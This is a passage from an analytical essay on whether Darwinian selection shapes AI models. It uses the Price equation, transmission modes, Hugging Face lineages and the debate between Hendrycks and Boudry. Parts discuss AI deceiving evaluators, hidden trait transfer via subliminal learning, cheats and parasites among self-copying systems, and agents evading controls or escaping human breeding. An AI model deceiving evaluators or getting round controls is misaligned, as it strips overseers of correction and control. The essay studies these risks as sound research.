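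The experiment shows that evolution between models and training within them can coexist, but not that they do so in the AI industry. Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for these laboratory populations than for commercial markets. The simulation used a fixed test to choose parents, whereas the demands on commercial models change with new benchmarks and users.

Another problem is that engineers direct change by noticing failures and designing corrections. Dalla Riva compares this to Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired. The theory can still hold if engineers and customers favour the same traits, because directed change then only speeds up the outcome. It fails when engineers change the goal, as when a company trains flattery out of models that its customers like for their flattery.

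### The case for calling training selection

A critic could object that this contrast relies too much on the details of training. Gradient training can have the same effect as evolution, even though it calculates a slope instead of trying random variants and keeping some of them.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple case. Their procedure mutates a network by adding to each weight a small random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It keeps the mutant if the error does not rise. If the error rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes this less likely, and otherwise restores the old network.

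When the mutations are small, each weight moves on average by

−(βσ²/2) × slope

per step. This is gradient training with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Suppose that σ = 0.01, β = 10 and the network has one weight, on a slope of 1. A mutation that lowers the error always survives, and one that raises it by 0.01 survives about 90% of the time. This slight imbalance moves the weight downhill by an average of 0.0005 per step. A typical mutation is about 20 times as large, so the resemblance appears only in the average over many runs. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues found that it also holds for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

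The result rules out the simple argument that training cannot be selection because it computes gradients. But the proof covers only a single network that mutates in place, and Whitelam and colleagues note that "a population of individuals is not required". Schemes where many networks exchange information, or where the shape of the network mutates, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes a more general case. Frank starts from the Price equation for a population with many traits and rewrites the change in their averages as

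Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where θ stands for the traits or, in a neural network, the weights. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each of them, and the metric M determines how far θ moves in response. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that many training programs carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

Under natural selection, M is the matrix of trait variances and covariances in the population, so Mf is the first term of the Price equation. Frank then considers the limit in which all members of the population become alike. In that limit, the slope f becomes an ordinary gradient, and the algorithm's designer chooses M. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate.

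Frank's law seems to contradict the earlier accounting because it puts the gradient step in the same place as selection, whereas the Price equation for a single model puts it in the transmission term. The disagreement comes from M, which is the trait variance in a population but a learning rate in a single model. When all members of a population are alike, their variance is zero, and so is the covariance between their traits and their fitness. The selection term in Frank's law remains nonzero only because the learning rate replaces the variance. Frank acknowledges this and describes the law as a way of dividing up change, with the population and the single model as two interpretations of one formula.

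Selection can only spread traits that some member of the population already has, as in Lo and Zhao's comparison. It therefore cannot make four equally honest models more honest, but gradient training can do so at once if developers can write an objective that rewards honesty.

The strongest argument for selection within training concerns reinforcement learning. A developer can have a model write many answers to one question, score them, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the members of the population are kinds of answer rather than models, their shares change. For example, if a model flatters in 20% of its answers before an update and 25% afterwards, flattering answers have a fitness of 25/20 = 1.25, other answers have 75/80 = 0.94, and the average is 1. Under the Price equation, the whole change is then due to selection. If the member is the model,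 the same update is entirely directed change, so the equation alone doesn't determine which description a transmission-mode argument should use.

Some training methods also use actual populations. Frank describes programs that run several learning agents side by side and occasionally replace a weak one with a clone of a strong one. Copying, death and inheritance are all real in these programs, and each agent undergoes gradient training between rounds of selection.

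### Shared mathematics and reproductive interests

Transmission-mode arguments apply only if the number of copies of a partner rises or falls with how well its host does. A training objective can be independent of that number, so a training process can resemble selection without meeting this condition.

A company might train a model to tell users when a cheaper rival would serve them as well. Each gradient step strengthens this behaviour if the objective rewards it, even though each such answer may lose the model a customer and eventually lead to fewer copies of it. If another habit would win the model many new users but leaves the error unchanged, training does not strengthen it. Natural selection would weaken the first behaviour and strengthen the second.

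Replacing gradients with mutations doesn't change what training favors. In the procedure of Whitelam and colleagues, a mutant's survival depends on the same error that gradient training reduces. Cloning strong agents doesn't necessarily change what training favors either, because the program clones whichever agents score well on the developer's test. The mathematics is compatible with any goal, including one that penalizes a model for spreading.

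The breadth of Frank's law also suggests that sharing a mathematical form with selection is not enough to create a reproductive interest. The law covers Newton's method of finding a maximum, Bayesian updating of beliefs, and the Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A Kalman filter has no reproductive interest, even though it shares this form.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly distinguishes genes from language models. He argues that genes have interests because what they do affects how common they will be in later generations. A deployed language model that deceives someone has no such interest, since "nothing about its future propagation depends on" whether the deception succeeds. Boudry accepts that drives for self-preservation could evolve if AI systems reproduced in the wild for millions of rounds.

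His claim about deployed models is too strong. If a model's deception keeps customers, its developer may sell it for longer and base the next model on it, so the deception can influence later models. But this influence comes from the company's decisions after training, not from gradient training, and its strength depends on how faithfully the next model inherits the behaviour.

### What passes from one model to the next

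Copying a weight file passes on everything the model has learned, and fine-tuning passes on most of it. Laufer and colleagues traced the fine-tuning links between models on Hugging Face.

Distillation transfers behaviour without copying weights, because the new model, the student, learns to imitate answers that an older model, the teacher, has written. The student can have a different design and different starting weights. It learns from what the answers contain, so the choice of questions affects what it inherits. If no question prompts the teacher to flatter, the student has little chance to learn flattery from the content of the answers.

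Training on text written by models, called synthetic data, can spread traits even more widely. Developers include some of this text deliberately, and some gets in because the internet now contains models' writing. A new model may learn from many earlier ones, most of them from other companies. Dalla Riva notes that language models change the world that later models adapt to, and cites research in which performance and diversity declined over generations of models trained on such text.

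Mixing also weakens selection over time. Suppose every successor of the four models with flattery scores from 0.2 to 0.8 learns from their pooled text, in proportion to their 1, 1, 2 and 4 copies. Each successor then scores 0.625, the same as the average under perfect inheritance. But the successors are now identical, so selection on flattery can have no effect in the next generation. If each successor had learned from only one model, the differences would have remained.

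Ideas also pass between developers. Drexler observes that one team can adopt another's published method immediately, while bats will never acquire the wings of birds. If a published method rewards answers in a way that leads to flattery, any company that adopts it may get flattering models without using any weights or text from earlier models that had the trait.

Frank distinguishes heritable learning, in which descendants start from what the parent learned, from nonheritable learning, in which they start from what the parent was born with. Fine-tuning is heritable, while training a successor from random weights with an old recipe is nonheritable, like most animal learning.

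Nonheritable learning can still guide evolution. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed this with a population of random 20-bit strings and a single target string. A random string has about a one in a million chance of matching the target, and every other string was equally useless, so selection alone had no partial progress to favor. Hinton and Nowlan then let each string try random changes during its lifetime. Strings that began close to the target found it more often and left more copies, although the copies inherited only the original string. Dalla Riva's bracket recipes work similarly, since training determines how well each recipe does, and the recipe is passed on.

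### Hidden inheritance in subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which distillation passes on an unwanted trait even after developers remove every trace of it from the teacher's answers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the original experiments and repeat them in many variations.

The teacher is a language model instructed to love cats. It receives lists of three-digit numbers and continues them with more numbers. Cloud and colleagues discard any reply that contains anything else and train a student model on the rest, without giving it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with published weights.

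If such transfer were common and robust, it would matter a good deal for the premise of inheritance. Models could pass on dispositions that nobody chose and that inspecting the data would not reveal, much as hosts pass on symbionts. Developers trying to direct change would then have to overcome inherited dispositions they could not see.

Part of the explanation is that the trait passes through a few places in the text. Schrodi and colleagues found that these are the places where teacher and student would have predicted different digits. When they left those places out of the training, the effect disappeared.

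Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complicated it can be. For each animal preference that transferred, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all of the weights. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1, another model with published weights.

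Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that usually precedes a chat model's conversation. In one test, the student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, under Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, at the best rank and with the same prompt present. With no system prompt, the figure after training was between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank.

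Nief and colleagues traced much of this to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. When they switched off the trained addition at that word alone, most of the effect disappeared. The student seems to have learned a response to that cue rather than a general preference for wolves.

This makes subliminal learning look like a poor channel of inheritance, at least for the published models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but the case there is less clear because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service adjusts the weights. The traits were also simple preferences for animals, trees and bands, so the results offer little evidence about whether a tendency to exploit users would pass in the same way.

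### Successors trained afresh

Inheritance is hardest to establish when a successor model starts from random weights, because anything it inherits from its predecessor has to come through data, methods and people's decisions.

In the flattery example, suppose the company trains every successor afresh and aims for a flattery score of 0.3. Through reused data and methods, each successor also keeps a share k of the difference between its parent's score and the old average of 0.5. The new average is then 0.3 + 0.125k, which is 0.425 with full inheritance (k = 1), 0.3125 with k = 0.1, and 0.3 with k = 0.

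At k = 0.1, the company's choice of target lowers flattery by 0.2, and selection raises it by 0.0125, a sixteenth as much. The successors also differ only a tenth as much as their parents did, so there is less variation for selection to act on next time. At k = 0, it makes no difference which models left the most copies. The first term of the Price equation is still 0.125, because flattering models left more descendants, but the second term cancels it.

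The value of k is hard to measure because successors resemble their predecessors for reasons other than inheritance. Two models that learn from nearly the same text will behave alike even if neither descends from the other. Dalla Riva proves an idealised version of this, showing that if two models predict the same body of text as well as possible and keep no unnecessary distinctions, they distinguish exactly the same states of the world. To show inheritance, a researcher would have to find that a successor resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles an unrelated model trained on the same data.

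Fresh training can still pass on some things faithfully. A company can reuse a data set, a reward formula or a written description of good behaviour unchanged. If one of these encourages flattery, every model trained with it may flatter, even if its starting weights are random. The lineage then consists of training recipes, and it lasts as long as developers keep using them.

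## Competition among developers as a source of differential reproduction

Developers keep using certain training recipes partly because they bring in customers, investors and government contracts. Competition could therefore make some lineages of AI common and end others, much as conditions in the beaker did with the phages. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, made the best-known argument that this will happen and that people will suffer as a result.

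### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues from Lewontin's conditions that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, by which he means that they will spread their own information at the expense of others. A system can be selfish in this sense without having intentions. For example, a liver fluke is selfish when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both.

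| Step in the argument | Hendrycks's reason | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems will be numerous and will differ | Companies, armies and private users want different things from them | Whether selection acts |
| New systems will resemble earlier ones | Developers modify old systems, or reuse their designs, data and training environments | Whether selection acts |
| Some kinds will spread faster than others | Customers adopt, and rivals imitate, systems that are accurate, cheap or hard to switch off | Whether selection acts |
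| Competition will outweigh safety measures | Companies and armies that hold back lose to those that don't | How strong selection is |
| Selfish systems will spread fastest | A system that breaks the law when nobody is looking has more options than one that never does | Which way selection pushes |

Hendrycks's requirement for resemblance is very weak, since any influence of earlier systems on later ones satisfies it. The flattering models that kept a tenth of their parents' differences would meet it, even though selection changed them only a sixteenth as much as the company's new target did.

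An appendix gives stricter conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith, which require new systems to retain their parents' differences "without developmental bias". A company that retrains every new model to flatter less introduces such a bias. The stricter conditions are sufficient but not necessary for selection to change a trait. Selection may therefore still act on the retrained models, but the conditions no longer guarantee that the trait will spread.

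Hendrycks relies mainly on the history of the field to argue that selection is strong. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Programs that learn for themselves later overtook it, and people understand them much less well. Hendrycks infers that competition makes developers give up safety for performance. The history fits that reading, but researchers deliberately switched to learning programs after seeing them do better, so the switch is at least as good an example of directed change as of Darwinian selection.

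He also puts the burden of proof on sceptics, writing that anyone who calls selection weak has to argue that AI will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that there will be little competition. But one of these conditions can be enough to make selection weak. The selection term of the Price equation is a slope multiplied by a variance, so selection has almost no effect when agents hardly differ, even if competition is intense.

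Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness also covers more than harm to hosts. He counts a system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves someone without a job, but the firm that runs the system may be pleased with it. Transmission-mode arguments concern harm to the host, which in this case is the firm. His prediction could therefore come true even if AI serves its hosts well and hurts other people. He also suggests that some systems will spread because they appear useful without being so, which is closer to virulence.

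### Tyler Cowen's request for a model

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for arguing entirely in words. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and Cowen thought that someone who put the probability of doom above 80% should have built one.

Cowen wanted the model to assume that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days, so that AIs evolve to please. He also wanted it to assume that people can use contracts that pay an agent by results when nobody can watch everything it does. An AI that shirked altogether would attract no further investment and so would leave fewer copies. Both assumptions concern the direction of selection, and Cowen accepted for the sake of argument that AI would evolve.

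Hendrycks seems not to have answered Cowen directly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on the earlier paper, restated the argument in words a few months later. Other researchers have since built models, and their results give Cowen's optimism only limited support.

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms buy machines run by AI. The software in each machine divides its output between consumer goods and new machines that carry the same software. A mutant program that makes slightly more machines therefore multiplies faster. If buyers can read the software exactly, the mutant machines sell for a low price, firms run fewer of them, and they die out. But if buyers' measure of performance is even slightly noisy, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

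Whether a mutation spreads depends on how its benefits and harms shrink with its size. Suppose a mutation of size *d* raises a machine's growth by *d* and lowers it by 10*d*² because buyers sometimes notice and pay less. A mutation of size 0.2 raises growth by 0.2 but lowers it by 0.4, so it disappears, while one of size 0.01 raises growth by 0.01 and lowers it by only 0.001, so it spreads. Better monitoring would raise the 10, but a small enough mutation would still spread, and many small mutations can add up to a large change.

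Ely and Szentes's model includes payment by results, and this fails to contain the selfish machines. However, the model assumes inheritance. Machines build machines with nearly the same software, and nobody rewrites it when consumer goods start to run short.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) allows for much larger changes between generations. In its model, AIs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each AI's successors get. An AI's immediate success is therefore a poor predictor of its line's future growth. Suppose program A gets resources for four successors, but each of its descendants gets resources for only one. Program B and all its descendants get resources for two. After three generations, A's line has four members and B's has eight.

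Fitness need not rise in this model, because a program can design a successor worse than itself. Harris proves that fitness reaches the highest attainable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. This requirement is much stronger than the loose resemblance in Hendrycks's argument.

Harris also shows that if people reward an AI both for being useful and for deceiving them about how useful it is, and the two rewards add together, both traits evolve. Harris suggests that objective tests might be safer than human judgement. Lo and Zhao similarly find that if people are too inaccurate in directing support to the systems that helped them, selection favours no helpfulness at all, even in AIs that depend completely on people.

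These models show which behaviours selection would favour in lineages that inherit them. They don't establish whether AI lineages inherit enough of their behaviour for selection to matter, which is doubtful where developers train each successor from scratch.

### Selection of firms and training methods

Weak inheritance between models may not matter, however, because competition can act on the companies and training methods that shape them. This is the strongest version of the argument from competition. Hendrycks gives part of it in reply to the objection that people, not nature, choose which AIs to copy. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) develops that objection by comparing AI to domestic animals. Hendrycks argues that people under competition have little real choice, and that if they pick whatever keeps them in business, there is no useful distinction between their choice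 and natural selection.

If one company's training happens to make its chatbot harder to give up than a competitor's, the company keeps more customers, raises more money and trains more models. Its training method then shapes a growing share of all models, even if each model starts from random weights. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter analysed ordinary firms this way in the 1980s, treating routines as what firms pass on. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) applies their view of markets to AI agents.

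Methods can also spread without any company growing, because companies copy one another. If a method that raises scores on a popular test has a side effect, the side effect may spread too. Suppose a new way of rewarding answers makes models 10% better at mathematics and adds 0.2 to their flattery score. If every company adopts it for the mathematics, the average flattery score rises by 0.2, even though no customer or engineer wanted more flattery. Biologists call such pairs correlated traits. Agents in the simulated market developed undesirable behaviour in this way.

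The simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly assumes that models with high scores attract funding and users, and therefore leave more descendants. This is plausible for models that other people can fine-tune. But if a company develops only one line of models, its next model will descend from the last one however well that one sold, unless the company fails or changes course.

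Directed change can also be a response to the market. Suppose four companies have equal market shares and their models have an average flattery score of 0.5. Each company sees in its own sales figures that flattery keeps customers, and each raises its model's score by 0.1, so the average rises to 0.6. No company has gained on the others and no model has left more descendants than another, so the selection term is zero and the whole increase is directed change, even though the companies made it in response to the market.

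Competition among developers supports much of Hendrycks's conclusion without any Darwinian selection among models. It gives less support to transmission-mode arguments. If developers build whatever makes money, how AI treats its users depends on who pays the developer and for what, and the way AI is copied matters only where it affects those payments. For example, a company could offer the public two versions of the same chatbot, one paid for by subscribers and the other by advertisers. Both versions would reach new users by the same route, but the company would have different reasons to please them.

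How closely developers follow the market also varies. A company with thin margins and impatient investors may have to copy a profitable practice within months, while one with loyal customers or rich backers can keep an expensive policy for years. Governments can change what is profitable for all companies at once, for example by fining those whose systems deceive customers, and companies can respond before any of them goes bankrupt. Hendrycks's claim that competition compels developers is therefore about degree, and his paper supports it with examples rather than measurements.

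### Chance among a handful of developers

Another problem with selection of firms is that only a few companies train the most capable models. In a small population, luck strongly affects which lineage survives. A company can fail because of a lawsuit, a quarrel among its founders or a badly timed investment, whatever its models are like.

Biologists often use the Moran process to calculate how much luck matters. It describes a population of fixed size N. At each step one member makes a copy of itself, with fitter members more likely to do so, and the copy replaces a random member. If one member is r times as fit as each of the others, its descendants eventually take over the whole population with probability

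(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

For a variant with no advantage, the probability is 1/N.

| Number of lineages | Variant 10% fitter | Variant equally fit | Variant 10% less fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.001 | practically 0 |

Among five lineages, a 10% advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over only from 0.20 to 0.24, and a variant with a 10% disadvantage still takes over about one time in six. Among 1,000 lineages, a variant with a 10% advantage is 91 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. On average, only one in 11 variants with this advantage will succeed, but a large population produces many new variants.

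Among five lineages, a variant twice as fit as its rivals takes over with probability 0.52, compared with 0.2 by chance alone. If one way of treating users doubled a company's growth, selection would be easy to observe. But a 1% advantage raises the probability only to 0.204. This weakens the application of Ely and Szentes's result to a few large developers, because in their model the mutations that go undetected in the market are the ones with tiny advantages.

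The Moran process is only a rough guide here, because AI companies differ enormously in size, new ones enter the market, and a failed company isn't replaced by a copy of a successful one. These complications change the numbers, but chance still has more influence on the outcome among five companies than among 1,000.

Selection also has little time to act. A variant with a 10% advantage needs 97 generations to go from 1% to 99% of a large population, and even the stronger selection in the earlier symbiont example took 54. In late 2026 the leading developers release new versions every few weeks to several months. If every release counted as a generation and came two months after the last, 54 generations would take nine years and 97 would take 16. Many releases are revisions of the same underlying model, so both would actually take longer.

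One lineage can take over a small population much faster than this. In a Moran process with five equally fit lineages, a lineage that takes over does so in four generations on average. That takeover is pure drift, and if the lineages differed slightly in fitness, it would still be mostly drift. A quick change in the leading models is therefore poor evidence of selection.

Hendrycks expects perhaps millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime, because AIs will eventually produce other AIs without waiting for people. Fine-tuning a small model can already take less than a day. People also fine-tune and share far more models than the leading developers make, so selection can act on more lineages.

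### Family trees on Hugging Face

The best evidence on those shared models comes from the family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face. Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep, close to the number in the symbiont example, but most are very shallow. The researchers counted 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. The parent was itself fine-tuned from a recorded model in only 40,922 cases (21%). Only 10,965 of the fine-tuned models (about 6%) had a recorded great-grandparent.

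Reproduction is also extremely unequal. A few famous models have thousands of offspring, and most have none. The same data contain about 120 million pairs of siblings, or about 1,250 siblings for the average fine-tuned model. Two fine-tuned models picked at random have about a 1 in 150 chance of sharing a parent, the same as if 150 parents had each produced an equal number of them. This figure is rough because it combines several years and many kinds of model, but it suggests that chance matters more than one would expect from the total of 1.86 million models.

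Inequality this large makes strong selection possible. If a trait doubled the number of offspring, it could spread from 1% to 99% of the population in 14 generations. We can't tell from the counts whether any trait has such an effect.

Sibling models are more alike than parent and child, judged by their descriptive labels. Cousins, which belong to the same generation, are also unusually similar, and models two generations apart are less alike than models one generation apart. Whole generations therefore seem to change together, as they would if many developers made the same kinds of modification.

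Model labels tend to change in consistent directions from parent to child. Licences differed in 15% of 320,065 parent-child links. If licences changed at random, each change would be about as common as its reverse, and no ranking of licences could match the direction of much more than half the changes. Laufer and colleagues found a ranking that matched 84%. The task a model performs changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes followed a single order. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, usually keeping or adding English, and their documentation was about half as long as their parents'.

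In the Price equation, these differences between parent and child count as directed change, not selection. But Laufer and colleagues suggest that the changes respond to pressure from the market or from developers' habits. The shift to English, for example, may reflect demand for English-language products. Directed change would then be following the market, as in the strongest version of the competition argument, but we can't tell from the family trees alone whether demand or habit is responsible.

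Developers also easily drop inherited licence restrictions. Descendants of models with restrictive commercial licences often carry permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms, even though the original company meant its conditions to pass to every later model. Developers might also remove a safety restriction that got in their way, but the study did not test this. Some of the licence changes may not be deliberate, because about 30% of derived models have documentation that mentions automatic generation.

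Later work has concentrated on establishing which models descend from which. Laufer and colleagues had to rely on the parentage developers declared. Other researchers look for signs of descent in the models themselves, but one such method needs the data used for fine-tuning. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) points out that malicious publishers are unlikely to disclose those data, and instead examines how a model's knowledge changes with fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* reconstructs whole trees, but assumes that no intermediate generation is missing.

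Better family trees would still not record how models treat people, the trait that matters most here. To measure selection on that trait, researchers would have to test parent models and their offspring for something like flattery, then check whether the flattering parents left more descendants because they flattered. The existing studies of descent on Hugging Face do not do this.

### Lasting longer without reproducing

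Some AI systems become common because they last, not because they leave descendants. Users who protested when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, for instance, wanted to keep that model, which is different from wanting it to have successors. Hendrycks's examples often combine survival and reproduction. A system that makes itself hard to switch off survives longer, but it does not necessarily leave more descendants.

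Suppose a vendor installs 1,000 customer-service systems, half of them helpful and half exploitative. Each year the firms that use them scrap 10% of the helpful systems and 20% of the exploitative ones. After ten years, about 174 helpful and 54 exploitative systems remain. The helpful share has risen from 50% to 76%, although no system has become more helpful and the total has fallen by about three-quarters.

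If the vendor keeps installing equal numbers of both kinds, the helpful share settles at two-thirds, because helpful systems last twice as long. If the systems produced their own replacements instead, the helpful kind would keep gaining until the exploitative kind disappeared, and new variants could build on the helpful kind's success.

Theorists disagree about whether selection needs reproduction. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection (2026)* treats both survival and reproduction as ways for a variety to persist, and recovers Lewontin's conditions as a special case. In a simulation in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), random combination kept producing new patterns, and the population became concentrated on the long-lived ones without any copying from a template. Prevalence also contributed, since patterns that were already common had more chances to take part in forming new ones.

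Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) provide the most explicit demonstration in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. They simulated two types of unit, A and B, that the environment produces and that cannot reproduce. An extinction destroys every unit at regular intervals, but the changes the units made to their surroundings remain and make the environment produce more units of the same type. Biologists call this niche construction, and their usual example is the beaver's dam.

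In one run, the environment at first produced B twice as fast as A, but only A altered its surroundings. With unlimited resources, A made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. In later runs, the starting rates were equal, but B lasted 20 time steps and A only ten. B dominated when neither type altered the surroundings, and A dominated when only A did. When both did, and A was twice as good at it, they ended up about equally common, so a longer life can offset a weaker effect on future production.

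Papale and colleagues replace heredity, a relation between parent and offspring, with what they call memory. A population has memory if its mix of types stays fairly stable over time, for whatever reason. Hendrycks's idea of retention is closer to memory than to heredity, since he says that retention does not require reproduction. His claim that selection acts on AI could then hold even where no model descends from another. For example, people might get used to a popular chatbot's manner, and unconnected companies might then build chatbots with the same manner because customers expect it.

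Memory alone is not enough for a transmission-mode argument to apply, because vertical and horizontal transmission both require a parent symbiont, a new symbiont and a second host. Papale and colleagues' units have no parents, so neither route applies to them. The chatbots that imitate a popular chatbot's manner are a similar case, unless their developers copied something from the original chatbot.

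A system that persists without being copied has no transmission mode. If a program has run in one bank for 30 years and nobody has copied it, it has not passed to banks founded by its own bank or to unrelated banks, so both terms of the fitness formula W(x) are zero, however well or badly it serves the bank. A program that ruined its bank would probably stop running too, so there may be few ruinous programs among those that have lasted 30 years. Vertical transmission also favours mildness, but it does so when milder descendants replace harsher ones, and an uncopied program has no descendants. Such a program would acquire a transmission mode if its bank founded other banks that took copies of it, or if unrelated banks copied it.

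## Human control over which AI systems are copied

People control the copying of nearly every AI system in use today, because they choose which models to release, build on or withdraw. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), argue that this makes AI more like dogs than wolves, and that Hendrycks therefore had no good reason to expect selfish systems. They accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that anyone can predict selfishness from those conditions alone.

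### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich draw on a 2009 book in which Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be far from a typical case of natural selection. The table lists some of the ways it can differ.

| Feature | Typical natural selection | A less typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Most computer viruses, which copy themselves without variation |
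| Reasons for success | Members do well because of their own traits | Cells in a growing body, which don't multiply because they are fitter |
| Reproduction | Distinct parents and offspring | Empires, which grow without having offspring |
| Size of changes | Mostly small steps | Products that engineers redesign from scratch |
| Lines of descent | Traits come from a few parents | Companies that borrow one another's ideas |
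| Direction | Nobody plans the variation or chooses the parents | Engineers do both |

Boudry and Friederich call the borrowing of ideas horizontal transmission, meaning that a trait crosses from one lineage to another. A transmission-mode argument is instead about a symbiont that moves between unrelated hosts. Boudry and Friederich think borrowing weakens selection because it makes lineages more alike, as training on pooled text does, and so leaves fewer differences for selection to act on. It does not follow that the resulting models are more or less likely to harm their users.

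Boudry and Friederich consider direction the most important feature. People can direct evolution by designing the variants, choosing among them, or both. Plant breeders, for example, sometimes use radiation to cause random mutations and then keep the few useful plants. Boudry and Friederich think choosing influences what evolves more than designing does, because the breeder's wishes determine what spreads even when the variation is random.

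### The comparison with domestic animals

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are a doubtful case, since most of them choose their own mates. By this test, AI is thoroughly domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and leaving varied copies of itself.

Wild animals tend to be selfish because staying alive and getting resources help almost any of them to leave descendants. A dog's chances of leaving descendants depend on people, who often kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding. Over many generations, this has made many breeds gentle and obedient. Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, yet its result is the opposite of the selfishness Hendrycks predicts for AI. Boudry and Friederich accuse him of using "natural selection" in two senses.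 They say he shows that AI meets a broad definition, which includes dog breeding, and then draws a conclusion that holds only where there is no breeder.

Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some people successfully breed dogs to be vicious, and an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping full control of their reproduction.

Hendrycks answers the breeding objection by arguing that competition leaves people little real choice. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it, and accidents were expensive. The legal settlements after the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But the harm done by a chatbot that gradually isolates its users is much harder to notice or trace than a plane crash, so customers and regulators may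 not punish the company that sells it.

### Breeding and the route of transmission

In the formula W(x) = v·F(x) + h(x), a symbiont gains new hosts through its host's offspring and through infection. A breeder with full control replaces both terms:

W(x) = B(x)

Here B(x) is the number of copies the breeder makes of a system that exploits its user at level x. The transmission route now determines only who receives the copies.

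Suppose a company sells two versions of a tutoring program, only one of which raises exam results. Each round, the company replaces every copy of that version with three new ones and every copy of the other with one. The version that raises results starts at 1% of all copies. After five rounds, its ratio to the other version has grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, and it makes up 71% of the total. The result is the same whether the company gives the new copies to current pupils' younger siblings or to strangers. If the company instead copies whichever version is cheapest to run, exam results no longer affect which version spreads, whoever receives the copies.

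The transmission route can still have an indirect effect by changing how much the breeder knows. A family that breeds a dog it has kept for years knows the dog's temper, which someone choosing a puppy from a photograph can't see. Similarly, if people copy AI systems they have used for a long time, they can select against harms that develop slowly and that someone new to the system would miss.

The route also matters when the company controls only part of the copying. Suppose the company makes two copies of a restrained program and one of a pushy program, while users pass on an average of 0.5 copies of the restrained program and two of the pushy one. The totals are 2.5 and 3, so the pushy program spreads faster even though the company favours the restrained one.

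### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026) that human control over which AI systems are copied may not last. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their breeder scenario, people set the selection criterion and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control, and whatever copies itself best becomes common. They warn that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheats and parasites, even among programs as simple as those in Tierra, an early experiment with self-copying code.

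This is nearly the same distinction that Boudry and Friederich draw between domestic and feral populations, but the two sides disagree about whether breeding is stable. Farmers have selected cows for their milk, which doesn't make the cows better at escaping. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues warn that this means "closing the very gap that enables human control" (quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a system can be dangerous without being very intelligent, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

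Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which developers have selected for strength for decades without making them harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate arises only if somebody programs it or blind selection produces it over thousands of generations, not from ability alone.

Chess programs are easy to control, however, because they can only choose moves. An agent that can write and run code has more ways to get around controls, and it might do so during an ordinary task simply because a control was in the way. Greater ability would then make agents harder to control even if they had no desire to dominate.

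### Many breeders or an ecology

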